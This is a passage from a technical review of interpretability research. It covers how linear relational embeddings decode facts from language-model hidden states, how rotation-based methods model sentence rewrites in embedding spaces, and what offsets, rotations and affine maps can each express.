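where s is Canada's hidden state and sᵢ is that of the i-th other country. Decoding the result ranks every token in the vocabulary. A simpler, noncontrastive version leaves out the subtraction and averages Jᵢs.

To score a relation such as country and capital, they find the model's own answer for each country and look up its rank in the lens output. The relation's score is minus the median of log₁₀(rank), so it is higher when the answers rank nearer the top. These are some of the results for OLMo 3 7B, with the scores converted back to approximate median ranks:

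| Relation | Faithfulness | Median rank of the answer | Subjects per distinct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and largest city | 0.92 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Country and capital | 0.88 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Person and native language | 0.92 | 49 | 30.6 |
| Landmark and continent | 0.92 | 270 | 189.4 |
| Star and constellation | 0.47 | 3,200 | 11.7 |
| Person and father | 0.07 | 5,100 | 1.0 |
| Person and university | 0.59 | 24,000 | 1.3 |
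| Company and CEO | 0.05 | 32,000 | 1.0 |

Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between the lens score and faithfulness was 0.7355, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 0.50 to 0.87. The interval is probably too narrow because many relations share subjects.

Rohweder and colleagues checked whether something simpler could explain the correlation. They controlled for the number of subjects per answer, because a relation with few possible answers might be easy for an LRE, and the correlation rose to 0.757. It was 0.755 when they controlled for how probable the answer tokens are in general, and 0.784 when they controlled for both. They also left out each type of subject in turn, because eleven of the relations are about people, and the correlation stayed between 0.696 and 0.799.

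Corpus frequency predicted faithfulness less well. In the same model, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with subject-object co-occurrence and 0.57 with the object's frequency alone. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found, because the model, the counting method and the measure of linearity all differ. The two explanations are compatible, since a fact that appears often in training may become prominent in the subject's hidden state.

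Linear decodability seems to depend on how prominent a particular answer is for a particular subject, which depends partly on the relation. For example, when the subjects are people, faithfulness is 0.92 for their native languages but 0.07 for their fathers. Rohweder and colleagues therefore go too far, if taken literally, when they conclude that linear decodability is largely a property of the subject's representation and not of the relation. The lens itself doesn't use the relation, but scoring it requires asking the model the relation's question first to know which token to look up.

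Faithfulness was much higher than the lens predicted for a name's gender, a person's university and a landmark's continent. People aren't known for having a male or female name, but when there are only two possible answers, a map can be right without the answer being prominent. The university result is partly an artefact, because only the first token of an answer counts. For 54 of 91 people that token was "University", so the map could match the model without identifying the institution.

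Faithfulness was lower than predicted for the father, mother and CEO relations, where nearly every subject has a different answer. It was close to zero for all three, so it could hardly fall further even if the answer ranked much lower.

The lens is also much worse at predicting which individual facts in a relation the LRE will get right, with a median correlation within relations of only 0.235. This is partly because the model confuses names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better.

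The choice of the eight reference subjects used in the subtraction can change the result a lot. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of the token "French" was 47 when none of the reference people spoke French, 115 when four did, and 665 when all eight did. The subtraction cancels what the French speakers have in common, which here is the answer. Without the subtraction, the rank stayed between 55 and 82, and this simpler lens also had a slightly higher correlation with faithfulness in OLMo, at 0.765.

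**Other models and prompts.** The lens predicted faithfulness in all seven models tested, but the correlation for the contrastive version was only 0.43 in GPT-J. In Qwen3 8B Base, this correlation was 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 after the researchers added a line break before the prompt. They made this change after seeing the low value and finding abnormally large hidden states at the first position. The fix is reasonable, but a correlation that depends so much on a line break needs testing on new relations with the prompt fixed in advance.

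### The constant selects the relation

Rohweder and colleagues also took LREs apart to see what each piece does. An LRE adds a constant to a part that depends on the subject. They combined the constant from the capital relation with the subject part from the largest-city relation, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. In the table, "own" means the unmodified LRE, and each number counts correct answers:

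| Relation | Subjects | Own subject part | Subject part from the other relation | Entity lens as subject part | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The subject part seems to make several facts about the subject available, and the constant selects among them. Suppose Canada's subject part gives *Toronto* a score of 5, *Ottawa* 4 and *Canberra* 0, and the constant for capitals adds 2 to every capital. *Ottawa* then has the highest score, 6. The same constant works for Australia because Australia's subject part gives *Canberra* a high score.

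An offset may therefore still play a part in factual relations by representing the difference between asking for a capital and asking for a largest city. It works only after a matrix has converted the subject's hidden state into scores for possible answers. This explanation is promising but needs a wider test, because the experiment covers only two pairs of similar relations and Rohweder and colleagues chose β partly by looking at some of the same subjects.

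### Sentence rewrites as rotations

Embedding models often output vectors of length 1, which all lie on the surface of a sphere. Adding an offset generally moves a vector off that surface. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, therefore describe the change from a sentence to its rewrite as a movement along the sphere. Their method, Rotor-Invariant Shift Estimation (RISE), works as follows:

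1. For a sentence n and its rewrite v, find the angle between them, arccos(n · v), and the direction in which the shortest arc leaves n.
2. Rotate the sphere so that n lands on a fixed reference point, and apply the same rotation to the arc's direction.
3. Average these movements over all training pairs to get one typical movement p.
4. For a new sentence, rotate p back to that sentence's position and follow the arc.

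They tested three kinds of rewrite: negating a sentence, making it conditional and making it more polite. GPT-4.5 generated 1,000 pairs for each kind in English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the real rewrite. The average score across three embedding models and all combinations of training and test language was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness.

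Movements learned in one language worked well in others. We would expect this if translation and negation both add roughly constant vectors, because the translation offset then cancels when we subtract a Japanese sentence from its negation. Freenor and Alvarez also mapped movements from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large into bge-m3. The scores were 0.80 to 0.82 for English, about 0.70 to 0.75 for most other languages and 0.63 to 0.66 for Zulu.

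The cosines are hard to interpret without knowing how similar each sentence already was to its rewrite. If a sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.8, predicting no change would score 0.8. The comparison with random movements of the same size is more informative. In English, RISE did 5 to 15 times better than these on a measure of improvement, so the learned directions are meaningful.

It is less clear that rotation is the reason. Freenor and Alvarez compared RISE with a mean difference adapted to the sphere and with a single rotation matrix for all sentences:

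| Method | English grammar pairs | Transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Mean difference on the sphere | 0.97 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| One rotation matrix | 0.99 | 0.25 to 0.62 |

The mean difference did about as well as RISE, although RISE detected negation more accurately in a separate test (93.0 percent against 87.2). Freenor and Alvarez take the failure of the single matrix as evidence that linear methods don't suit curved spaces, but a shortage of data could also explain it. In 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 pairs can't determine a full rotation, and sentences in a new language may lie partly in directions that the training pairs didn't cover. RISE learns only one movement, so it has about as many free parameters as an offset, and for small angles it behaves much like one.

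### What each kind of map can express

Here is an invented example with four musicians. The first number in each vector is +1 for a trumpeter and −1 for a guitarist, and the second is +1 for an American and −1 for a Briton. The vector for *trumpet* is (0, 1) and the vector for *guitar* is (0, −1). The table shows where the best offset, rotation and affine map send each musician:

| Musician | Vector | Right answer | Offset | Rotation | Affine map |
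|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American trumpeter | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| British trumpeter | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| American guitarist | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| British guitarist | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The average difference is (0, 0), so the best offset leaves every vector where it is. The nearest instrument is then right for only two of the four musicians, and no other offset does better. Rotating the vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise moves the information about the instrument to the second number, which makes the nearest instrument right for all four. But rotation preserves distances, so the two trumpeters are still 2 apart and neither lands exactly on *trumpet*. The affine map copies the first number into the second position and replaces the first with zero, which discards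 nationality and puts each musician exactly on the right instrument.

Affine maps also have limits. Suppose the answer to some question is "yes" for the American trumpeter and the British guitarist, and "no" for the other two musicians. Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0). Affine maps send midpoints to midpoints, so no affine map can send one pair to "yes" and the other to "no". The model would need a nonlinear step. It is unknown whether affine maps fail to link companies to their CEOs for a similar reason.

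More flexible maps also need more data to fit. In 1,024 dimensions, an offset has 1,024 free parameters, a rotation has 523,776 and an affine map has 1,049,600. This is a likely reason the unconstrained map that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to factual claims did so badly. An LRE needs less data because its matrix is computed from the model's derivatives, but we can't do this when we have only the embeddings of two separate texts.
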